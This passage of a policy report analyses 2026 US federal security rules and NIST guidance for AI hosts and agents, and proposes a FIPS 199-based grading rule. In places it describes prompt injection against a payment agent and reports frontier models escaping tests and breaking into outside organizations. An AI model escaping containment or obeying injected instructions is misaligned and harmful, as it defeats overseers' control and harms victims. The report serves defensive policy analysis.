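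Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, told Federal News Network that the agency chose a three-day deadline rather than a 24-hour one because agencies should be able to meet it. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, doubted that more than a hundred agencies could keep up that pace. Lawyers at the firm Wiley called the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). Federal patching deadlines used to average two to three weeks, so even agencies that always met them will have to patch the most urgent flaws much faster.

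Compliance figures may be unreliable when they appear. CISA will track progress on a dashboard that relies on agencies to update it, and many agencies have blocked the internet addresses that CISA scans from, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). An agency that blocks the scans can look safer than it is. The directive addresses this by requiring agencies to maintain CISA's scanning access and to confirm every quarter which of their addresses face the internet (CISA, 2026).

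### The reported directive on language models

In early June, Federal News Network's *CISA close to issuing new cyber AI directive* (2026) reported that CISA would soon order agencies "to secure large language models". CISA is not publicly known to have issued such a directive.

The report was probably describing Directive 26-04. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, spoke only of directives on fixing and managing vulnerabilities and declined to give details. A week later CISA issued 26-04, which covers that subject, and MeriTalk's *CISA Orders Agencies to Update Their Vulnerability Management Policies* traced it to the same speech. Andersen used the plural "directives", so CISA may have been working on another. But when CISA warned about AI-driven attacks on November 30, it referred organizations to 26-04 for patching, according to MeriTalk.

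### Keeping logs

Agencies need logs to find intruders who got in before a patch was applied. On May 22, 2026, OMB issued new federal logging rules in Memorandum M-26-14. The memo cancels a 2021 memo that, in OMB's view, made agencies keep vast amounts of data with no clear use. Each agency must now submit a plan for monitoring events in real time and investigating attacks afterward, according to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026). FedScoop reported that logs must remain searchable for at least six months and retrievable for at least a year.

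The new deadlines don't start until CISA publishes its logging reference architecture, a technical model that OMB wanted within 90 days, by August 20, 2026. Agencies then have 90 days to submit their plans and 120, 180 and 320 days to reach three successive levels of capability, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. If CISA published the model on August 20, the first level would be due on December 18, 2026, and the third on July 6, 2027. One analyst questioned how much harm the administration might do by canceling the old rules before the new ones were in place, according to CyberScoop.

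M-26-14 implicitly covers AI hosts. It explicitly covers operational technology, the equipment that controls physical processes, which in a data center includes power and cooling. But it replaced a long list of required log types with broader goals, so whether the benefits office records every prompt and response, as Guo and Tomlinson recommend, will depend largely on its own plan.

### AI that a cloud company runs

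When an agency rents AI as a certified cloud service, the provider must follow FedRAMP's rules. The rules in FedRAMP (2026), a notice published six days after Directive 26-04, cover every certified cloud service, including both payroll software and hosted AI models, and set no separate deadlines for AI.

FedRAMP's new rules on finding and fixing flaws become mandatory on December 7, 2026. FedRAMP had planned for June 2027 but moved the date up to match the directive. Most services certified through the older Rev5 route were still scanning for flaws once a month, which FedRAMP called insufficient. A provider that misses the date can keep its certification until March 7, 2027, under a corrective plan that FedRAMP will disclose to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification.

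These rules are stricter than CISA's in one way. A provider must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they can't. Under CISA's table, that assumption would give an unexploited flaw in B's controllers a 60-day deadline instead of letting it wait until the next upgrade. The same flaw could therefore have a fixed deadline in a commercial cloud but not in an agency's own server room.

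The rules are also more flexible. A provider can sometimes block the route to a flaw instead of fully repairing it, and it can miss CISA's deadline for an exploited flaw if it has a valid technical reason. The agency remains accountable either way. It must check which of its systems the provider runs and get updates on their patches, according to InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04*.

### Defense, intelligence and the buildings

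Two instruments directly address AI security, and both apply to defense and national security agencies. One is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) of June 5, which directs defense, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on data center security. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could mean sharing information, testing together or providing technical support. The memorandum doesn't require the companies that run the data centers to do anything.

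Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 directs the Defense Department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it acquires, and to include the framework in its contracts. Contractors have no new duties until the framework is in their contracts. Congress has already ordered something like the proposed minimum standard, but only for the Defense Department.

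The main civilian rule for data center buildings is OMB's Memorandum M-25-03, which implements the Federal Data Center Enhancement Act of 2023. The act called for minimum requirements for agencies' new data centers, in areas such as uptime and protection against power failures, break-ins and natural disasters. It relies on FISMA's existing duties for information security. These requirements would apply to a new agency site built for AI, but they have little to do with accelerators or models. The act was due to expire on October 1, 2026, so unless Congress has extended it, the memo no longer has that law as a basis.

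Federal rules require agencies to secure operational technology, such as power and cooling systems, but government auditors found that agencies weren't taking the required steps. In October 2026, after those findings, a coalition was urging CISA to issue a directive on operational technology, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026). A new directive might get agencies' attention, but it would also add to the requirements they hadn't met.

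### Do AI hosts need rules of their own?

There is a strong case for rules that don't mention AI. An AI gateway is software on a server, so Directive 26-04 applied to it from the first day without anyone having to decide whether it counted as AI. Rules tied to a particular technology also go out of date. The government changed its term for AI in September 2026, and a patching deadline that depended on the old term would have needed a rewrite. Staff who maintain hundreds of systems are more likely to follow one set of deadlines than two.

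The gateway example supports this argument, because the general rule sets a short deadline for the gateway and requires an investigation when one is needed. The controller example shows a gap, but the gap isn't specific to AI. CISA omitted spread from the factors for every kind of system, and it could add it for all of them.

Prompt injection, such as a fraudster hiding instructions in a medical report, is harder to address with general rules. Directive 26-04 applies to flaws that have an official identifier and, normally, a patch. The Wiley lawyers point out that CISA's guidance doesn't address flaws for which no patch is available. Prompt injection has no patch to install, so there is no installation deadline to meet. Good logs might help investigators find the document after the money is gone. M-25-21, the memo on high-impact AI, leaves system security to the authorization process.

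FISMA's general duty covers the fraudster's attack, but none of the binding rules described here would require the agency to stop an agent that reads strangers' documents from also issuing payments. NIST is drafting controls for agents, but the drafts are not binding.

The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. Federal rules already cover the ordinary software on AI hosts, where the main question is whether agencies will comply. The rules are too lenient about systems that are not exposed but whose compromise would spread to others, and they contain almost nothing specific about what an agent may do with its permissions.

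| Instrument | Whom it binds | What it requires | By when | Does it reach AI hosts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal officials | Stronger defense of government systems; a voluntary testing framework for AI developers | July 2 and August 1, 2026 | By implication |
| Directive 26-04 | Civilian agencies; contractors only through their contracts | Fix flaws by deadlines based on four factors | December 7, 2026 | By implication |
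| M-26-14 | Federal agencies | Plan, keep and use security logs | Up to 320 days after CISA publishes its model | By implication |
| FedRAMP's vulnerability rules | Certified cloud services | Find, assess and fix flaws continuously | December 7, 2026; FedRAMP revokes certification after March 7, 2027 | By implication |
| M-25-03 | Agencies that build data centers | Minimum requirements for new sites | Underlying law due to expire October 1, 2026 | By implication, at agencies' own new sites |
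| NSPM-11 | Defense, energy and intelligence officials | Work with industry on data center security | No known deadline | By name |
| Fiscal 2026 defense act, section 1513 | Defense Department; contractors only through their contracts | Develop a security framework for the AI it acquires | Contractors' duties start when contracts include them | By name, for AI the department acquires |

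## Federal guidance written for AI, and how finished it is

The binding rules don't stop an agency from letting the same AI agent read strangers' documents and issue payments, which is a large gap specific to AI. NIST and other agencies are writing guidance that could close it. If that guidance were finished and agencies had to follow it, the fourth premise would be false. As of early December 2026, most of NIST's part was unfinished, and no known rule specifically required agencies to follow any of it.

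### How guidance becomes an obligation

NIST normally publishes a draft, collects comments and then issues a final text. A draft doesn't change what an agency must do. Under the notice in Guo and Tomlinson's data center draft, agencies may use the draft's ideas immediately, but current requirements stay in force until NIST finishes the new publications.

A final text binds people only if someone with the authority tells them to follow it. The Secretary of Commerce can make a standard mandatory, OMB can order agencies to use it, FedRAMP can demand it of cloud providers that want a certificate, and an agency can write it into a contract. Lawyers at the firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), point out that contractors must implement SP 800-53, NIST's control catalog, under federal procurement rules and FedRAMP, whereas NIST's guide to supply-chain risk applies only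 to particular purchases. They think the data center draft may end up in contracts too, and they urge companies to comment so that the final version leaves them enough flexibility. (Their firm helps companies write such comments.)

An agency can also require a control while it is still in draft. For example, the official who authorizes workload B, the hypothetical agent that approves and pays disability claims, could refuse to sign until B meets the draft control. But an agency with few security staff probably won't look for drafts, even though it may need the extra protection most.

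### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists general security outcomes that any organization can aim for. The Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) adapts it to AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 with three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting AI systems, "Defend" covers using AI to protect networks, and "Thwart" covers resisting attackers who use AI. The profile therefore separates three roles of AI that policy documents often confuse.

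An outcome is less specific than a control. An agency can agree that it should limit access to its AI systems and still disagree with its auditor about what access to the payment system to allow. The profile is more useful for deciding what to work on first than for settling such disagreements. Feedback at a workshop on the profile led NIST to plan something more practical, which became the project to write overlays for AI, according to NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*.

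### The overlays for AI systems

NIST published a concept paper for the overlays on August 14, 2025, and an annotated outline of the one for predictive AI on January 8, 2026. It plans an introductory volume and four more, which together cover five use cases:

| Planned volume, in order of release | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605A | Predictive AI | A model that forecasts equipment failures |
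| IR 8605B | Generative AI | The comment assistant (A) or the vulnerability model (C) |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | A company that trains models |
| IR 8605D | Single agents and groups of agents (two use cases) | The claims agent (B) |

In the outline, NIST (2026) planned to release drafts of the introduction and the predictive volume by the end of June 2026, and to finish the series in 2027 if it had the resources. On December 2, NIST's project page still listed only the concept paper, the outline and a change of name. Unless NIST published a draft without listing it there, both drafts were five months late.

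NIST's series covers AI agents last. NIST may have started with predictive AI because federal agencies have used it longest, but fraudsters are more likely to exploit an agent that can make payments than a model that schedules repairs.

Every moderate-impact system must already apply least privilege (NIST control AC-06), which means giving each user only the access a job requires. In the overlay outline, for example, NIST leaves this requirement unchanged and adds an explanation for AI. The control applies to software services and AI agents as well as people. Organizations should consider giving each training process and each running model its own identity, and should limit each service account to particular datasets, model files and computing resources. If the benefits office used a model to predict which claims need a closer look, then under this reading of AC-06 the model could open claims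 but not the payment system, and the logs would show which service had opened which file.

NIST worked through 11 controls this way. It added an explanation to each and set a new value for only one, so that organizations would also scan for vulnerabilities when a system goes into use and after significant changes to its model. It didn't change the wording of any requirement. But six of the 11 aren't in the moderate baseline, so an agency that adopted the overlay would have new work to do. For one of the six, a control against data leaking out of a system, NIST suggests testing whether an attacker can extract training data through the model, with the frequency based on how sensitive the data is. These tests would help protect workload C.

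NIST can't simply reuse the predictive overlay to cover agents. In one example, the overlay recommends checking incoming data for commands, much as programs detect attacks on databases. That may work for sensor readings, but it could miss an instruction hidden in a medical report.

The outline also covers only moderate-impact systems, an assumption NIST asked for comments on. B and C might both rate as high-impact. An agency could start from the high baseline and add the overlay, but the outline doesn't cover what AI requires at that level. A finished overlay wouldn't be compulsory by itself either, since NIST expects organizations to tailor and apply its controls "on an as-needed basis".

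NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes the existing catalog as a common foundation for managing AI risks, with methods similar to those for any other software. Starting there is sensible and saves agencies from learning a second system, but it also means the overlays can only help agencies that already carry out the ordinary controls.

### The data center draft and the supercomputer overlay

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson's draft, is an early step toward them. It covers only the computing environment, analyzing threats and making basic recommendations as groundwork for later guidelines. Those guidelines would become one part of a framework for the whole data center.

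Most of the draft's recommendations have no thresholds, so it would be hard to tell whether an operator had complied with them. For example, Guo and Tomlinson want operators to monitor the AI gateway rigorously, but they don't specify how long to keep its logs or how fast to respond to an alert. One of their clearer recommendations is to require a person's final approval for critical actions, such as putting a new model into use.

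NIST has already followed this process for supercomputers, publishing a threat analysis, SP 800-223, in 2024 and then writing an overlay, SP 800-234, with other agencies, national laboratories, companies and universities. Guo and Tomlinson cite the overlay as a 2026 publication and don't mark it as a draft, so it is probably finished. An agency that runs a model on its own supercomputer could use it now. But NIST wrote it for scientific computing, and an AI data center's access zone has many more functions, including filtering prompts from the public.

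NIST took about two years to go from analysis to overlay for supercomputers. At that pace, an overlay for AI data centers would arrive in late 2028 at the earliest, although NIST could move faster by reusing parts of the supercomputer overlay.

### The October practices for testing AI agents

Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that models had escaped their tests and broken into real organizations. NIST, NSA and CISA then published advice on containing such models, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, and it has ten voluntary practices in five stages.

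To prepare, developers should restrict each agent's permissions and network connections, use machines that they discard after a single test, and keep agents from coordinating as they did in the Hugging Face break-in. The agencies recommend building a way to shut agents down quickly and practicing it. Developers should then monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitoring itself works. After an incident, they should keep the evidence, stop the agents and confirm the containment is sound before restarting. They should also inform the affected parties, the government and the public.

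The agencies also want outside auditors involved and want both people and AI systems to test the safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reported that METR's president had told Congress this matters because AI companies, which have too much data for people to read, rely almost entirely on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models they test.

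Most federal agencies use models that someone else trained, so they are not the main intended audience. The issuing agencies say only that the practices "may also apply" to organizations that deploy such agents. Government teams that test advanced models fit the intended audience better.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that none of the organizations hit in the summer's incidents were training or testing an agent at the time. He counts roughly 30 incidents that the four companies disclosed, about half of which affected an outside party. State Department forms were among the targets. He also complains that the practices tell developers to monitor the model, its software, the host and the network, but leave out the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts.

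He sells security services, but his objection is fair. If an escaped agent attacks a federal agency's website, the agency will learn little from advice on how to run a test. His complaint about tokens is weaker, because the practices refer to a separate CISA and NIST report on protecting tokens, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

### Advice for organizations that use agents

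The benefits office would get more help from guidance on adopting AI agents that CISA (2026) announced five months earlier, on May 1. CISA wrote it with the NSA and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The agencies urge organizations to introduce agents gradually, with human oversight. According to a passage quoted in the vendor TinyFish's newsletter, organizations should expect agents to behave unexpectedly until standards mature, and plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The benefits office could, for example, hold each payment for a few days so that staff can cancel it, but it would lose some of the speed that made the agent attractive.

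In October, CISA and the same four countries' cybersecurity agencies published advice on keeping AI services available. Attackers can use up an organization's allowance of AI computing or run up its bill until the service stops. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* describes a ranking with cyber defense at the top, core business functions in the middle and routine tasks such as drafting emails at the bottom. Organizations would reserve capacity for the top group and slow down the bottom one when demand peaks. The agencies also advise operators of critical infrastructure to keep a way of working by hand. This advice addresses the danger of depending on AI more directly than the rest of the guidance. But B would probably be in the middle group, because the ranking is based on what keeps an organization running rather than how badly a claimant would suffer.

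### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, with no new regulatory requirements, though the government may later turn it into law.

Each company promises four layers of oversight: its own technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. The controls should keep its models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or test method. The companies will meet regularly to set standards. If each one picks and pays its own auditor, the accord will have the same weakness ProPublica found in FedRAMP's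 assessments.

The accord could reduce attacks that begin inside AI companies, and an outside auditor may catch problems that a company would prefer to overlook. It does much less to protect the machines that host federal work. Microsoft and Amazon, which run two of the largest clouds, didn't sign it, and it doesn't cover how a host should separate one customer from another or what an agency may let its own AI agents do.

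### The change of name

The same day, the president signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), the order behind the government's new term for AI. According to the text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the order uses the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so for now the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

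That could change, because the president's science adviser must propose a new legal definition and assess whether it should modify, expand or replace the old one. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that the proposal was due within 60 days, by November 28. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means AI that surpasses people at everything. If Congress adopted a definition close to that, a security rule for "SI systems" might no longer cover a modest claims agent running on an open model. Defining a standard's scope by what a system can access and do would avoid this problem.

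### Draft dates and adoption dates

| Guidance | Dates so far | Adoption as a federal requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Overlays for AI systems | Concept paper August 14, 2025; outline January 8, 2026 | None; final texts planned for 2027 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Preliminary draft December 2025 | None known |
| Supercomputer overlay, SP 800-234 | Cited as a 2026 publication | None known for AI hosts |
| Guidance on adopting agents | May 1, 2026 | None; advice only |
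| Data center analysis, SP 800-239 | Draft July 27, 2026; comments closed September 25 | None; guidelines to follow |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | None; voluntary |
| Practices for testing agents | October 16, 2026 | None; voluntary |

The fourth premise therefore holds for agents, where it matters most. NIST has the right project to fill the gap in the rules on agents, but the volume on agents is the last in a series that is already late. OMB or FedRAMP would then have to adopt it, and agencies would need time to comply. NIST hopes to finish writing in 2027, the same year that Haigh, of Britain's NCSC, expects attackers to have open models as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra.

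### Could a standard come too early?

Some delay may be worthwhile. A standard that arrives too early can entrench bad practice, because agencies buy whatever auditors check for. If the government had required a prompt filter on every AI system two years ago, agencies would have bought filters, passed their audits and perhaps felt safe giving an agent access to the payment system, even though some hidden instructions get past any filter. OMB says the 2021 logging rules it canceled this year went wrong in a similar way.

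The administration also objects to regulation more broadly. The purpose clause of Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register) credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". But in October, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to make federal AI safety standards and independent testing mandatory, according to *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026).

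The case for waiting is strongest for techniques that are still changing, such as isolating customers on a shared accelerator or filtering a model's output. If NIST specified one method now, operators might keep using it after researchers had broken it. The October practices anticipate that new technical solutions will keep changing the details.

It is much weaker for limits on what an agent may do. Least privilege, restricted network connections and a way to shut a system down are old ideas, and the October practices tie many of their recommendations to the existing Cybersecurity Framework. A rule that no agent may both read documents from the public and release payments doesn't depend on any particular model or chip. It would still make sense if filters got better, and the government could relax it if someone solved prompt injection.

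Bad practices can also become entrenched while the government waits. Agencies are signing contracts and building agents now, and an agent launched with too many permissions is harder to restrict once staff have organized their work around it.

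## How to grade the sensitivity of an AI workload

A ban on AI agents that both read strangers' documents and release payments would change how a benefits office works but wouldn't affect an assistant that summarizes public comments, which can't pay anyone. Whoever writes a minimum standard therefore has to sort workloads before choosing safeguards. The case for new standards concludes that workloads should be sorted by sensitivity, and agencies have had an official way to do that since 2004.

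### The federal method

Agencies follow NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), better known as FIPS 199. For each type of information on a system, an official estimates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and picks one of three levels:

| Level | Harm | What it might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | The agency still does its main jobs, but noticeably less well; minor financial loss |
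| Moderate | Serious | The agency does its main jobs much less well; significant financial loss; significant harm to people, short of death or life-threatening injury |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | The agency can't do one or more of its main jobs; major financial loss; deaths or life-threatening injuries |

The standard writes the result, the security category (SC), like this:

SC = {(confidentiality, impact), (integrity, impact), (availability, impact)}

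Most systems hold several types of information. The official takes the highest confidentiality rating among them, then does the same for integrity and availability. The highest of those three ratings becomes the level of the whole system:

System level = max(confidentiality, integrity, availability)

FIPS 199 gives the example of a power plant that supplies a military base. The plant's control system holds sensor readings, which aren't secret but must be correct and available, and routine office records, which rate low for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Combining the two gives the system a low rating for confidentiality and a high rating for integrity and availability, so its overall rating is high. The plant's managers then raise confidentiality to moderate, because a leak of details about the control system itself could help an attacker. The method therefore lets managers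 use their judgment to raise a rating, but not to lower it.

The system's level determines which of the three control baselines applies. Agencies can tailor a baseline, but they can't opt out of the underlying standards. NIST's *Minimum Security Requirements for Federal Information and Information Systems*, the companion standard, notes that FISMA doesn't provide for waivers.

The ratings leave out how likely an attack is. According to NIST's 2008 rating guide, SP 800-60, they also generally leave out safeguards that would reduce the damage. The information is just as sensitive with those safeguards in place.

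### Rating the three workloads

Here is how the hypothetical comment assistant (A), claims agent (B) and vulnerability model (C) would probably rate:

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | System level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: comment assistant | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
| B: claims agent | Moderate | High | High | High |
| C: vulnerability model | High | Moderate | Low | High |

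The comments that A reads are public, so on their own they would need no confidentiality rating, but every system gets at least a low rating because it has passwords and settings to protect. Integrity matters more because an attacker who made A drop one side's arguments could lead the agency to issue a rule that ignores serious objections, and a court might throw the rule out. Staff who read the original comments would probably notice, but safeguards like this don't lower the rating. If A stopped working, staff would read the comments more slowly.

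B handles medical and financial records. These are controlled unclassified information, which isn't classified but which a law or policy still restricts. NIST's *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), a working draft, says such information needs at least a moderate confidentiality rating. B's integrity rating is high because someone in control of B could divert payments across the whole program. Its availability rating depends on how long an outage lasts. A day without B would do little harm, but after several weeks the agency would be failing at one of its main jobs.

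The 2008 guide's test for confidentiality is whether an adversary could use leaked information to gain control of other agency assets. A list of unpatched flaws in federal systems would help an adversary do that. A corrupted ranking would delay some repairs, which is serious but fixable. During an outage, analysts could use the original reports.

B and C therefore get the same baseline for nearly opposite reasons. C's owner must also meet the high baseline's availability controls, or justify tailoring them away, even though a week-long outage of C would affect almost no one. National security systems use a more precise method. *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022), from CNSS, the committee that governs those systems, keeps the three ratings separate when officials choose controls. C could then have strict secrecy controls and modest backup controls.

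### Grading by data or by attacker

The Defense Department assigns cloud services an impact level of 2, 4, 5 or 6, based mainly on the kind of data they may hold but also on the harm a loss would cause. Level 2 is for public information and other unclassified information without special restrictions. Level 4 is for controlled unclassified information. Level 5 is for more sensitive controlled unclassified information and for unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret.

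These levels are easy to apply because the data are usually labeled already. They are less useful for agents. A version of B that could only read claims would hold the same data as the version that pays them, so both would probably be graded level 4.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research institute RAND, defines five security levels by the class of attacker each should stop from stealing a model. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals who go after easy targets. Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states, and level 5 should stop their top-priority operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) likens an attack at the top level to one by 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of anything public, working for years and spending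 up to $1 billion.

RAND wrote its levels for the developers of advanced models, so applying them to federal workloads takes some guesswork. The ratings below are illustrative and treat the theft of data or money like the theft of a model. Workload A appears twice because the agency could run it on an open model or on a vendor's best closed one.

| Workload | FIPS 199 (how much harm?) | Pentagon (what kind of data?) | RAND (which attacker?) |
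|---|---|---|---|
| A on an open model | Moderate | 2 | 1 or 2 |
| A on a vendor's most advanced model | Moderate | 2 | 4 or 5, for the weights |
| B | High | 4 | 3, since criminals want the money |
| C | High | 4 or 5; 6 if classified Secret | 4 or 5, since foreign intelligence services want the list |

FIPS 199 rates B and C equally, and both above either version of A. RAND's scale puts B and C at least one level apart. It also ranks the second version of A above B, because a foreign government would want the model more than a few thousand disability payments.

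Harm is the best basis for a federal grade because it changes more slowly than attackers do. RAND assumes an amateur attacker can spend up to $1,000 on an operation. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on the Zero Energy test network cost $168, although no security staff were watching. A scale based on budgets would need constant revision as attackers change. The likely attacker still matters, but more for deciding how strong the protections should be than for deciding which workloads need them.

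### Does FIPS 199 already suffice?

There is a good argument for grading AI workloads with FIPS 199. The method gives false payments and outages the same weight as leaks, and it already applies to every unclassified civilian system. It also allows agencies to develop "additional security designators", so an agency could add one for AI agents without changing the standard. NIST's page for FIPS 199 still carries the 2004 text, and the fact that the scale has lasted 22 years counts somewhat in its favor.

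Permissions are the first problem, because officials rate the types of information on a system but not the programs running on it. NIST left programs out for simplicity, assuming that the information would already represent the worst case. That assumption holds for B because the information it produces includes payment instructions.

Suppose a scheduling assistant reads staff calendars, and whoever set it up saved time by giving it an administrator's access token, a digital key that also opens the payment system. The assistant has never made a payment, and nobody expects it to. An official who lists the assistant's information finds calendars and meeting notes, and rates its sensitivity low. The payment system has its own authorization, so it falls outside the assistant's boundary. The token is system information, which agencies must protect as well as the most sensitive user data on the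 same system, but here that data is only calendars and meeting notes.

A careful official could still catch the problem, because the 2008 guide warns that attackers can use one agency system as a proxy for attacks on others. But the warning is one sentence in a long discussion of integrity, and the official has an incentive to overlook it, since a higher rating means more work. The payment system's own controls might not help either, because the token would be valid.

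People who work on AI security consider permissions a leading problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranks the field's priorities, drawing on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. Rules for what agents may do in outside systems came third in importance, one place above confidential computing. Several authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services, so they have a commercial interest in the ranking.

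Combined records are better covered, at least in the written guidance. Under the 2008 guide, officials should raise a rating when harmless pieces of information become sensitive together. The 2024 draft gives the example of three lists that each contain names, addresses and phone numbers: one of newsletter subscribers, one of people who have applied for retirement benefits, and one of undercover officers. A leak of the third list could get someone killed.

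An AI assistant makes it easy to combine records that reveal more together than they do separately. Suppose a law enforcement agency connects one to its parking permits, travel claims and staff directory. None of the three identifies an undercover officer on its own, but a user could expose one by asking who has a permit and files travel claims but isn't in the directory. Someone with access to all three could already have worked this out in a few hours, but the assistant reduces the work to one question, which an intruder could ask through a clerk's account. An official who rated the three collections separately would miss this risk, and would have to redo the rating whenever someone connected another collection.

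The method does not suit model weights well. Officials look up types of information in a catalog that dates from 2008 and sorts information by area of government business, such as disaster management or housing assistance. NIST was still using that revision when it released the catalog as a dataset in April 2026, according to its *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation says one gap in existing standards is that they do not define weights and checkpoints as critical data.

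An official can work around this by asking what a thief would gain. The weights of an unmodified open model are worth nothing to a thief, who can download them. C's weights are as sensitive as the vulnerability reports they were trained on. If the agency fine-tuned B's model, a fraudster who stole the weights could test fake claims on the model in private until one passed, so the theft could lead to a loss of integrity.

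A vendor's closed model is harder to grade. Its theft would cost the vendor a lot of money and might help a foreign rival, but a benefits office that rents the model would lose very little. FIPS 199 defines harm by its effects on the organization and on individuals. It also tells officials to consider "the overall national interest", which is the best available reason to rate the model's weights high, though an agency official can hardly judge the national interest alone.

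The FIPS 199 scale of low, moderate and high therefore works as well for AI workloads as it does for payroll systems. But agencies lack an instruction to consider everything an AI workload can reach before they choose a level.

### When ordinary and sensitive workloads share a host

Suppose a cloud company runs B on the same group of servers as 40 comment assistants like A, each from a different agency. Should the whole group of servers meet the requirements for B?

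If all 41 workloads take turns on the same accelerators and the operator treats the host as one system, the highest-rating rule applies B's high ratings to all of them. Then 40 agencies pay for protection that public comments don't need. Some might move to a cheaper server that nobody maintains, which would leave them less secure.

The operator could instead give B its own servers, storage and encryption keys. B would be just as sensitive, since safeguards generally don't count toward the grade, but its information would no longer be on the same system as the comment assistants. A system's boundary excludes connected systems that have their own authorizations, so the comment assistants can then go back to moderate.

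But all 41 probably still depend on the same management plane, and an intruder who took it over through a comment assistant could reach B. The management plane must therefore meet B's requirements, however well the operator has separated everything else. The standard's rule about passwords and keys supports this, because it bases their protection on the most sensitive user data.

Isolation can therefore justify weaker protection for the parts of a host that a sensitive workload doesn't use, but never for the parts it shares. Thiergart and colleagues use a similar idea in their draft for top-level security. They keep machines with direct access to the weights in small enclaves and apply somewhat looser rules to the rest of the network. But the rest is also disconnected from outside networks, so isolation loosens the rules only slightly.

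The operator should also have to prove the isolation, since its customers normally can't check it. Until someone has tested the isolation, it is safer to assume there is none. NIST lists system partitioning and process isolation among the controls it may add to its overlay for predictive AI, but its outline gives no details on them yet.

Without B, the highest availability rating would be low, because the 40 comment assistants each rate low. But if the host failed during a busy season, 40 agencies would be short of readers at the same time, and some would miss legal deadlines. Losing all 40 assistants at once could be serious, which is the definition of moderate, even though no agency rated the loss of its own assistant that high.

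A rating based on the maximum impact doesn't account for harm that adds up across tenants. NIST's 2024 draft lists large supporting systems among the reasons to adjust a rating, so the federal method can account for this harm. But individual agencies lack the information to make that adjustment, because each can see only its own assistant and only the operator knows who all the tenants are.

### A grading rule

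These problems can be solved with a rule that keeps the three levels of FIPS 199 and changes what officials look at.

1. List everything the workload can read, change or command, including on systems with their own authorizations. A permission counts even if the workload has never used it. An instruction in the prompt not to use it doesn't remove it, because an attacker may be able to override the prompt.
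2. Assume that an attacker controls the workload. Rate the worst leak, the worst action and the worst outage as low, moderate or high. The leak includes whatever someone could learn by combining records, and the weights if they aren't public.
3. Use the highest of the three as the workload's grade, but keep all three for choosing controls.
4. For each shared part of the host, take the highest rating of any workload that depends on it. Raise the rating if losing all of those workloads together would be worse.
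5. Record separately whether a foreign intelligence service would probably want the data or the model. This doesn't change the grade, but it calls for stronger versions of the controls.

For each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, the rule comes down to two formulas:

Workload = max(harm through its own information, harm through what it can reach)

Shared part = max(rating of every workload that uses it, harm if all of them fail together)

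The information for this exists, but in different hands:

| Input | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Permissions on every connected system | The agency's account administrators |
| The records it can retrieve and their original access rules | The offices that own the records |
| How long the work could go on without it | The managers of the program |
| Whether the weights are public, and what went into them | The model's owner |
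| Which other workloads use the same machines and management systems | The host's operator |

A, B and C keep their levels. The scheduling assistant goes from low to high because of its token. If the agency removes the token, the assistant goes back to low the same day. The rule's main attraction is that it rewards agencies for removing permissions their agents don't need, since removing one costs far less than meeting the high baseline.

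### Where the rule gives doubtful answers

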